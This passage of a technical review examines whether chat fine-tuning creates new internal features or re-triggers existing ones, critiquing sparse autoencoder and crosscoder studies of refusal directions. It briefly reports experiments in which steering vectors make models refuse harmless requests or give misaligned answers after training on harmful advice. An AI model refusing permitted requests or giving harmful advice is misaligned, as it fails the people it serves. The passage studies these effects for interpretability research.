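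SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as many training tokens. But the chat-model SAEs were also trained on chat data, so the gap doesn't measure what is new in the chat models. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data would be a fairer comparison.

The drift measurements use identical tokens. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and kept only those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0%, 17.1% and 12.7% of tokens at the early, middle and late layers (the median across models). On them they computed two ratios:

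$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $f$ is the set of latents active on the token. The Explained Ratio (ER), which ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models. Galichin and colleagues read any value below 1 as a sign that the SAE captures something specific to the chat model. The Intersection Ratio (IR) is the overlap between the two sets of latents. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so about 18 to 67 of the 100 active latents were the same in both models.

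An ER below 1 is fairly easy to get because the filter makes the denominator large. When two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 19% of the squared length of either one, so any SAE whose error is under 19% of the squared length will score below 1 on every selected token. Suppose a new feature accounts for 10% of the chat activation's squared length, and the SAE misses it completely but reconstructs everything else perfectly. On a token with a cosine just under 0.9, the ratio is about 0.5, which is in the middle of the reported range.

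A more direct measure would ask how much of the change the old dictionary can express. Let $\delta = x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}$ and $\hat\delta = \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{base}})$. Then

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \delta - \hat\delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

is the share of the change that the SAE reproduces. Errors the SAE makes equally on both models cancel out. In the example above the missed feature is part of $\delta$ but absent from $\hat\delta$, so it would lower the score.

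The IR has a different weakness because it treats each latent as either on or off. A latent that falls from barely active to zero leaves the set just as a strongly active one would. *From Weights to Features* (2026) also runs a frozen base SAE on the same tokens, but it averages the size of each latent's change, so small changes near zero have little effect on the result.

### How much of the refusal direction old latents can rebuild

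At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the latents of the base SAE by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. They then took the top 64 from each list and looked for the non-negative combination of their decoder vectors that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

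The latents chosen using chat activations reached a cosine of 0.51, while those chosen using base activations reached 0.34. Only 5 of the 64 were on both lists. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model repurposes existing features, which are different from the ones that respond to harmful prompts in the base model.

A cosine of 0.51 means the reconstruction captures only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, because that share is the square of the cosine. The remaining 74%, which matches the normalised error of 0.738, could consist of old features outside the top 64, SAE error, or something new.

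We also need a chance baseline. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) confirms this indirectly, since its dictionary for the model has 73,728 latents at 32 per dimension. On average, 64 random directions capture 64/2,304, or 2.8%, of any fixed vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.17. With only non-negative weights, about half of the random directions point the wrong way and get a weight of zero, so the figures drop to roughly 1.4% and 0.12. Both sets of latents are clearly above these chance levels.

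But these latents were selected from the dictionary, and selection can greatly increase the share captured by chance. Suppose all 65,536 dictionary vectors were random and we picked the 64 best aligned with the refusal direction. The dot product of a random unit vector with that direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. The 64 largest dot products are all more than about 3.1 standard deviations above zero, and their squares add up to $S \approx 0.32$. The best combination of the 64 vectors captures a share of $S/(1+S)$, about 24%.

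| Vectors combined | Cosine with refusal direction | Squared length captured |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random, non-negative weights | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| 64 random, any weights | 0.17 | 2.8% |
| 64 latents chosen on base activations | 0.34 | 12% |
| Best-aligned 64 of 65,536 random | 0.49 | 24% |
| 64 latents chosen on chat activations | 0.51 | 26% |

Galichin and colleagues didn't select for alignment, so the fourth row isn't the exact null for their experiment. Their criterion is related to it, though. Let $\bar d_i$ be how much more active latent $i$ is on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and let $v_i$ be its decoder vector. Because the decoder is linear,

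$$\mu(\hat x \mid \text{harmful}) - \mu(\hat x \mid \text{harmless}) = \sum_i \bar d_i\, v_i$$

The left side is the SAE's version of the refusal direction. Choosing the largest $\bar d_i$ in the chat model therefore picks the largest positive terms of a sum that approximates the chat model's refusal direction, as long as the SAE reconstructs the activations well. We should expect these latents to rebuild that direction better than latents chosen on the base model. The gap between 0.51 and 0.34 confirms that fine-tuning or the prompt format changed the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't show whether the change used features the base model already had. The fit is incomplete partly because the method leaves out every latent that is less active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

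A large enough dictionary of the base model's latents can reconstruct a new direction regardless of what the direction means. In two dimensions, the old vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to exactly (1, 1), even if the base model never used the diagonal for anything. A dictionary with 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions has about 28 vectors per dimension and almost certainly spans the whole space, so with enough latents and freely chosen weights, the error would go to zero for every direction. The relevant measure is therefore how few latents the reconstruction needs compared with one from a control dictionary.

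Korznikov and colleagues, who also wrote *Feature Drift*, built such controls. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the decoder vectors frozen at random values, so that only the encoder and biases could learn. One of these explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE of the same type. When the vectors could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the figure was 79%. In a synthetic test where the true features were known and some were much more frequent than others, three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features despite explaining about 71% of the variance. They don't report how well the random dictionaries transfer to chat models. If a random dictionary transferred as well as a trained one, the success of base SAEs on chat models would be very little evidence that the features were already in the base model.

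The causal results are better evidence for Galichin and colleagues' claim. Removing the direction rebuilt from 64 chat-chosen latents weakened the chat model's refusals about as much as removing the full refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The direction rebuilt from base-chosen latents did much less in both tests. So the 26% includes a part that matters for refusal. But the tests lack a comparison with the full refusal direction diluted with random noise until its cosine with the original is also 0.51. If the diluted version worked equally well, any vector with that much overlap would work, and the old latents would add nothing to the explanation.

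These interventions were also all done in the chat model, so they show that a combination of old dictionary vectors matters for refusal after fine-tuning, but not whether the base model used those vectors for anything similar.

### Reallocation or a sensitive encoder

A low overlap between active latents could mean that fine-tuning reallocated the model's features, or that the SAE's encoder reacts strongly to small changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a large gap between raw activations and SAE activations, which could also have either explanation.

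Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment covers further fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat. The starting and fine-tuned models then processed the same test examples. This table gives the cosine similarity between them at the end of training, using an SAE with 262,144 latents.

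| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra interprets this as large semantic drift hidden behind nearly unchanged activations. But a cosine of 0.96 is a bigger change than it seems. If two vectors of equal length have that cosine, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector.

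Raw cosine is also affected by whatever all activations have in common. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a token-specific vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the token-specific vectors before and after fine-tuning had a cosine of only 0.6, the full activations would still have a cosine of $(9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96$. The SAE subtracts a constant before encoding, which may remove much of what the activations share. So 0.96 and 0.557 could be two measurements of the same moderately large change. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would show how much of the gap comes from this shared part.

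Thresholds are another possible cause. In these SAEs, a latent is zero until its input passes a learned threshold. If the threshold is 2, a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 switches the latent off. In a large dictionary, a small rotation can also move activity from one latent to a near-duplicate, which counts as a total change even though the meaning is about the same. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a similar case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One method kept the fine-tuned representations so close to the originals that a standard similarity measure gave 1.0, but the overlap in SAE latents was only 0.67. The similarity measure ignores rotations, but a large rotation is unlikely because the method penalised any difference between the representations.

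The size of the change in raw activations doesn't fully explain how much the SAE activations changed. At layer 22, tool-calling training changed the raw activations slightly more than refusal training did (0.976 compared with 0.980) but changed the SAE activations far less (0.873 compared with 0.707). The direction of the change seems to matter too, but this evidence is only suggestive because each task had its own test texts and tool calling had just 13 of them.

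Fine-tuning may also concentrate its changes in a few latents, which diffuse noise wouldn't do. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found large shifts in only a small subset of SAE latents. It then set progressively more of the most-shifted latents to zero and concluded from the model's accuracy on a mathematics test that these latents are tied to particular abilities.

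Neither *Feature Drift* nor Chopra's study includes a control that measures how the encoder responds when nothing meaningful has changed. One could add random noise to the original activations until their cosine with the originals was also 0.96, then run the SAE. If the SAE cosine fell to about 0.56 again, reallocation would not be needed to explain the drop.

Plain noise might be too easy a test, though. Spread over the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, noise with 28% of the activation's length adds only about 0.8% of that length along any one encoder vector. The changes from real fine-tuning are much more concentrated. In Chopra's data, a single direction accounted for 33% of the variance in the change at layer 22 for logical inference, and 79% at layer 7. A tougher control adds each real difference between the two models to the activation of a different, randomly chosen token. This keeps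 the size and typical direction of the changes but breaks their connection to the input. Chopra perturbed activations along the main directions of change and counted how many latents switched on or off, but compared those directions only with one another.

Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds would also help. If features have new triggers, the same latents should switch on for the same kinds of input in every run, but near-ties in the encoder would probably be resolved differently from run to run.

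### Testing the direction in the base model

Adding $r_F$ to the base model's activations tests whether the base model could use the direction, which none of the earlier checks does. If the behaviour appears, the model's later layers responded to the direction before fine-tuning.

A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the result needs controls. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusal in models that answer questions about images, uses a random direction of the same length and a direction computed from the same examples with their "answered" and "refused" labels shuffled within each category. Shuffling this way keeps the topics the same but removes the consistent link to refusal. The study also notes that successful steering doesn't prove that the unmodified model normally computes its decision through that direction.

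Refusal passes the basic test. Du and colleagues report that refusal directions transfer from fine-tuned models to base models, and *Base LLMs refuse too* found the same thing earlier. This transfer is the strongest reason to think that refusal training connected new inputs to something the base model could already do.

Transfer from the base model to its fine-tuned versions was uneven. Adding the base model's own refusal direction to its activations on harmless prompts raised refusals from 1% to 59%, so the base model already has a working refusal direction. The same vector produced refusals 85% of the time in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 instruction data, but only 8% of the time in Meta's Instruct version, which was fine-tuned separately from the same base model. The Tülu version seems to have kept the base model's readout of this direction. The Instruct version may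 have lost it, or the vector may have been too short to have an effect there. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating it with vectors of matched length would.

If $r_F$ has no effect in the base model, probes don't detect it there, and the base dictionary reconstructs it no better than chance, it is reasonable to hypothesize that fine-tuning created a new feature. But the base SAE may have missed a rare feature, or fine-tuning may have moved the feature's direction. The next step is to search for directions that only the fine-tuned model has, for instance with the crosscoders that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) study in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

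## Comparing feature dictionaries without counting one concept twice

A crosscoder's joint dictionary gives each latent one decoder vector for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model, which makes latents specific to the fine-tuned model easy to spot. Such a latent may represent a concept that fine-tuning created, but a crosscoder can also learn one when an existing concept has only gained a new trigger. In that case, the dictionary may contain the concept twice.

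### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, partly to follow features from layer to layer and partly to compare models. For a comparison, both models process the same text, and the crosscoder reads their activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$ at one layer. It computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent $j$, then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own decoder vectors:

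$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}} + b_j\right), \qquad \hat h^{m} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}$$

Here $m$ stands for either model, the $e_j$ are encoder vectors and the $d_j$ are decoder vectors. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

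The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of its two vectors and keeps most latents at zero.

A penalty that adds the lengths of a latent's two vectors encourages latents that belong to one model. Suppose a latent's fine-tuned vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Shrinking the base vector to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the single vector formed by concatenating the two, it would fall only from 1.005 to 1, so it would do little to push the short vector to zero.

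After training, the relative length of the two vectors sorts the latents:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

A latent is shared if $R_j$ is near 0.5, base-only if it is near 0, and fine-tuned-only (or chat-only, for a chat model) if it is near 1. Exclusive latents are either base-only or fine-tuned-only. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different scale, on which a latent is chat-only if its base vector is at most one-fifth the length of its chat vector.

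Kissane and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024) trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most latents were either shared by both models or specific to one, with about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific latents.

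A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two places if it activates on the same data, even if its direction differs. We need nearly the opposite here, because a new trigger changes which inputs activate a feature but keeps its direction. The crosscoder has only one activation $f_j$ for both models.

### Why a new trigger can look like a new feature

Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction $d$, of length 1. Token 1 is an old trigger that activates refusal in both models. Token 2 is a new trigger that activates it only in the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder has to reconstruct $d$ on token 1 for both models, and on token 2 it has to reconstruct nothing for the base model and $d$ for the fine-tuned one. Here are four dictionaries it could learn, with the penalty given before multiplying by $\lambda$:

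| Dictionary | Squared error | L1 penalty | Latent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, active on token 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One shared latent, active on both tokens | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared latent on token 1, fine-tuned-only latent on token 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Base-only latent on token 1, fine-tuned-only latent on both tokens | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One latent can't fit both models because its activation on token 2 would have to be 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. Even with the best activations and vector lengths, the squared error is 0.38.

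Both dictionaries that reach zero error contain a fine-tuned-only latent with the decoder vector $d$, although the base model already used that direction. Sorting latents by relative length would therefore classify this one as a new feature in either case. If fine-tuning had moved the trigger entirely from token 1 to token 2, an exact reconstruction would need one latent exclusive to each model and no shared latent.

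The last row of the table also shows a problem that Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling. Both models have the feature on token 1, but the dictionary describes it there with two exclusive latents. The L1 penalty is 3 in both of the last two rows, so the training loss doesn't favor the more sensible one.

Two latents that Kissane and colleagues describe as cherry-picked show how hard such differences can be to interpret. One base-specific latent seemed to fire when the assistant starts to respond to an instruction. One chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace outdated representations of user–assistant interactions. The two models could also be activating the same concept a few tokens apart, and Kissane and colleagues don't report a test that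 would decide between these explanations.

The L1 penalty causes another error even when the triggers haven't changed. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1, and the base model has the feature at strength $c$, where $c$ is less than the fine-tuned model's strength of 1. If $b$ is the length of the latent's base vector, training minimises $(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$, so

$$b = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2)$$

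With $\lambda = 0.6$, a feature at strength 0.3 in the base model gets a base vector of length zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. A feature that fine-tuning only strengthened would then look new.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both errors. For each chat-only latent, it finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

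$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot y_i}{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

They calculate $\beta_j$ for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. This gives two ratios, depending on the targets.

For the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, the targets are what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. A high value means the base model has the feature but the dictionary left it out, which is called Complete Shrinkage. In the example with $c = 0.3$, the ratio is 0.3.

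The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's reconstructions as targets. A high value means other latents already reconstruct the feature for the base model, which is a sign of Latent Decoupling. Shared latents should score near 1 on both ratios. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if it is chat-only and has $\nu^r < 0.5$ and $\nu^\varepsilon < 0.2$.

In the two-token example, the fine-tuned-only latent in the last row has $\nu^r = 0.5$ and just misses the cut-off, because the base reconstruction contains $d$ on one of the two tokens where the latent fires. With three new triggers for every old one, $\nu^r$ would be 0.25 and the latent would pass. In the row above, the fine-tuned-only latent fires only on token 2, where the base model has no refusal, so both ratios are 0 and the latent passes easily, even though its direction already existed in the base model.

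A low ratio shows that the base model lacks this direction on the tokens where the latent fires. We'd expect that from a new feature, but also from an existing feature with a new trigger. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that their method can't distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

### What changed with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder involves multiplying each latent activation by the combined length of that latent's two vectors, then keeping the activations with the largest products in each batch, an average of $k$ per token, and setting the rest to zero. There is no direct penalty on length, so training has less reason to shrink a useful base vector to zero. Because the number of active latents is limited, the dictionary with 2 latent activations in the table is better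 than the one with 3.

They trained both kinds on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. Sorting by relative length gave very different counts:

| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, choosing those with the longest chat vectors relative to their base vectors. The BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific latents at every cut-off. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

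Base-only latents nearly disappear, which suggests that many of those in the L1 crosscoder were artifacts. The chat model's activations are also generally larger, which pushes all the latents towards the chat side of the scale and may explain part of the drop.

The L1 crosscoder also contained direct evidence of duplicated concepts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired strongly in mostly different contexts. A few almost never fired strongly together, and these are the best candidates for an old direction with new triggers. The pairs that often fired together look more like Latent Decoupling. These pairs account for only 3% of the chat-only latents, so near-identical latents explain a small part of the excess.

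BatchTopK still favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. To avoid this, they tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and didn't increase the number of chat-only latents that passed Latent Scaling.

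### What the causal tests add

The next question is whether these latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat-side contributions of a set of latents $S$, and passed the result to the chat model's later layers:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}}$$

They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. The baseline was the base model's activations with nothing added.

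In 512 chat conversations, replacing every latent's base contribution with its chat contribution reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start of the response. The two crosscoders did almost equally well on this test, but relative length identified the important latents better in the BatchTopK crosscoder. There, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific by relative length reduced the early divergence slightly more than the other half. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's.

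This is good evidence that relative length is misleading under the L1 penalty, but weaker evidence about which features are new. If fine-tuning had only connected refusal to a new trigger, adding the refusal direction on the new tokens would also make the hybrid behave more like the chat model. Testing whether the old readout can use the direction would require passing $h_S$ to the base model's later layers as well, which this experiment didn't do.

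The crosscoder also missed a lot. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that its reconstruction of the difference between the models recovered 60% of the divergence, but so did its reconstruction error. (The effects aren't additive, so the percentages can sum to more than 100%.) An SAE trained directly on the difference $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ did better, recovering 88%, compared with 30% for its error. In the two-token example, this difference is 0 on token 1 and $d$ on token 2, so one latent can describe it without duplication. But the difference still doesn't show whether the base model used $d$ elsewhere.

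An SAE trained only on the chat model has the reverse problem. It would probably learn one refusal latent that fires on both tokens, and the old trigger would partly hide the new one. Dumas and colleagues argue more generally that a chat-model SAE will have trouble detecting latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for them. This helps researchers find what changed, but a chat-specific latent does not necessarily represent a new concept.

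### What the surviving latents respond to

Minder and colleagues found that many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had clear interpretations. One fired when a user placed the Eiffel Tower in Texas but not when the user placed it in Paris. Another activated at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". A third fired on a request for the current gold price, which the model can't look up, but not on a question about what determines the price.

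Several were related to refusal, and they had different triggers. This table gives the highest activation of four of them on four prompts:

| Latent | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
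| 24613, harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384, stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |

If these were four copies of one refusal feature that differed only in their triggers, adding any of them to an unrelated prompt should produce much the same refusal. Minder and colleagues tried this with two of them, on a question about making cheese. With latent 70149, the model said it couldn't provide instructions because cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With latent 20384, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese.

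The latents therefore carry the reason for a refusal as well as the tendency to refuse. They are probably intermediate concepts that feed into refusal, which would make them part of refusal's detector. Adding each latent while ablating the general refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found would test this. The refusals would stop if the latent depends on that direction and continue if it can cause refusal another way.

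A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the model has refused, including when the reply is an unexplained refusal to say where Paris is. It seems to record that a refusal has happened, so it can't have caused the refusal's first words.

It is much less clear whether the base model lacked these concepts. Recognising stereotypes, jokes and false statements must have helped it predict web text, and Du and colleagues found that truth directions survive fine-tuning. The Eiffel Tower latent might be an old representation of falsehood that now responds specifically to a user's claims, or it might be a new combination of "false" and "the user said this". The crosscoder can't distinguish the two, because either would be active in the chat model and missing from the base model on the same tokens.

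The chat template makes this harder. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mostly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations there. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at template tokens alone reduced the divergence as much as, or slightly more than, the more chat-specific half of the latents did. The chat model seems to collect information about the request at these tokens. Little in a base model's training would have encouraged this, even if the model represents the same information on the words of the request. Kissane and colleagues avoided the official template because it often breaks the base model. They found fewer chat-specific latents, although their smaller dictionary may also have contributed.

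### Whether newer crosscoders separate triggers from directions

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at exclusive latents in several of Anthropic's models. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many individual latents responded to unrelated contexts. The base and fine-tuned models also had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, on similar subjects, which would be odd if fine-tuning mainly added concepts.

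Experiments with synthetic data reproduced the high firing rates of exclusive latents. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents fired more often. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to be useful on more tokens to reduce the total error as much.

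The equal numbers had a different cause in their simulations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two synthetic models the same pool of features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both models at once became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. Because the models shared every feature, this is the clearest demonstration that changed triggers alone can produce exclusive latents. The researchers call this a plausible explanation for the real models, but it remains uncertain.

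A concept can be counted twice even when the numbers of base-only and chat-only latents differ. If fine-tuning adds triggers and keeps the old ones, the dictionary can have a shared latent for the old triggers and a chat-only latent for the new ones, with no base-only latent.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for features that must have the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced the penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The remaining exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. However, the two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents, which is a sign that fine-tuning changed the triggers of existing features.

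Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Only A's latents and the shared ones can reconstruct A, and likewise for B. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, it found more of those 102 than earlier designs did, but it usually produced more false positives too. Some of these were shared concepts it had labelled as exclusive.

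This design doesn't solve the two-token problem. A shared latent on token 1 and a dedicated fine-tuned latent on token 2 still give a perfect reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken mostly compared unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, they found "mirror features", the same near-duplicates on both sides. They also caution that a latent exclusive to one model shows only that the representation is exclusive, since the other model may still be able to use the concept.

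Their exclusivity score is more useful for our question. They transfer a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other, using a map like the one Chen and colleagues fitted, and steer both models with it. A language model then rates how similar the effects are, with less similarity giving a higher exclusivity score. Running this on a base model and its fine-tuned version would test whether the base model can already respond to the direction.

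Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did steer the model from before fine-tuning. They studied ten models, each narrowly fine-tuned, for example on false facts or bad medical advice. They trained their crosscoder with an added loss term that makes the non-shared latents predict the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. They then took the three latents with the highest relative length on the fine-tuned side.

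Several of these latents worked in the original models too. Adding the main latent from models fine-tuned on harmful advice made the original models start giving misaligned answers. Adding another made both the original and fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the first latent's direction was a capability already present in the original model but normally inactive. So a latent can have nearly all its length on the fine-tuned side and still point along a direction the old readout can use.

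Other cases are less convincing. One latent came from a model that had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Adding the latent's vector to the original model made its answers agree with the claim. But the vector may combine old directions for cakes, heat and the number, and the original model could respond to each of those without having represented the false claim. Another latent came from a model that had learned to express a preference for cats. It made the original model produce text about cats, dogs and dolphins, but with no clear preference for cats.

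Kassem and colleagues also trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative lengths all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the crosscoder produced no false differences. This was an easy test because both copies had the same activations. A harder test would compare two models that share all their directions but activate some of them on different inputs.

None of these designs directly separates a changed trigger from a changed direction, but the cosine similarities between decoder vectors contain some of the missing information. These are the patterns we should expect from an ideal crosscoder:

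| Change in the fine-tuned model | Expected latents |
|---|---|
| Same triggers, changed direction | One shared latent whose two vectors have low cosine similarity |
| New trigger, same direction | A fine-tuned-only latent parallel to the base vector of another latent |
| New feature | A fine-tuned-only latent with no close match among the base vectors |
| Stronger response to old triggers | One shared latent with a longer fine-tuned vector |
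| Constant shift | Possibly no latent, only a changed decoder bias |
| New effect | No change at layers before the new readout |

A reader raised the possibility of a constant shift in a comment on the post by Kissane and colleagues. If fine-tuning makes a feature active all the time, the crosscoder can avoid the sparsity penalty by adding the feature to the fine-tuned model's decoder bias. Anyone who looks only at the latents would miss this change.

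### Checks on a latent reported as new

The first check is to find the nearest base decoder vector. The search should include the base vectors of both shared and base-only latents, and ideally those of a separate SAE trained on the base model. The best match among 73,728 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so a similarity of 0.5 is far above chance but falls well short of showing that two directions are the same.

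A similarity cut-off of 0.9 is probably too strict for finding old features. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared latents had a similarity above 0.9 between their own base and chat vectors, so a search at that threshold could miss about two in five old features even when the crosscoder had already matched them. No chat-only latent in that crosscoder had a similarity above 0.9 to any shared or base-only latent, but this doesn't rule out new triggers for old directions. It would be better to set the threshold from the shared latents and to report the nearest match for every latent instead of the number above the threshold.

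If two latents match closely, the next step is to compare the contexts in which they fire. If both fire strongly on the same tokens, that suggests the dictionary has split one shared feature. Firing on different tokens suggests a new trigger, particularly if the base latent has a clear meaning and steering with either vector has the same effect. The comparison should include ordinary text as well as chats, because the base model may use the direction only in documents that don't resemble conversations.

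Latent Scaling comes after this comparison. A high ratio means that the base model already had the direction on these tokens, so the latent isn't evidence of a new trigger or a new feature. If the ratio is low, the next step is to project the base model's activations onto the latent's chat vector across a much wider range of text. Consistent, interpretable peaks in other text would suggest an old feature with new triggers.

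A final check is to retrain the crosscoder with another random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one of their crosscoders three times. A latent in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, while one in Llama for American exceptionalism appeared in two. Retraining is a good way to catch accidental splits, since different dictionaries can have the same L1 loss and the starting values may decide which one training reaches. But it won't show that a latent is an existing feature with a new trigger. Both error-free dictionaries in the two-token example contain a fine-tuned-only latent for refusal, so that latent could appear with every seed even though the base model already had the direction.

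## Tracing which components drive the feature, with entity tracking as the example

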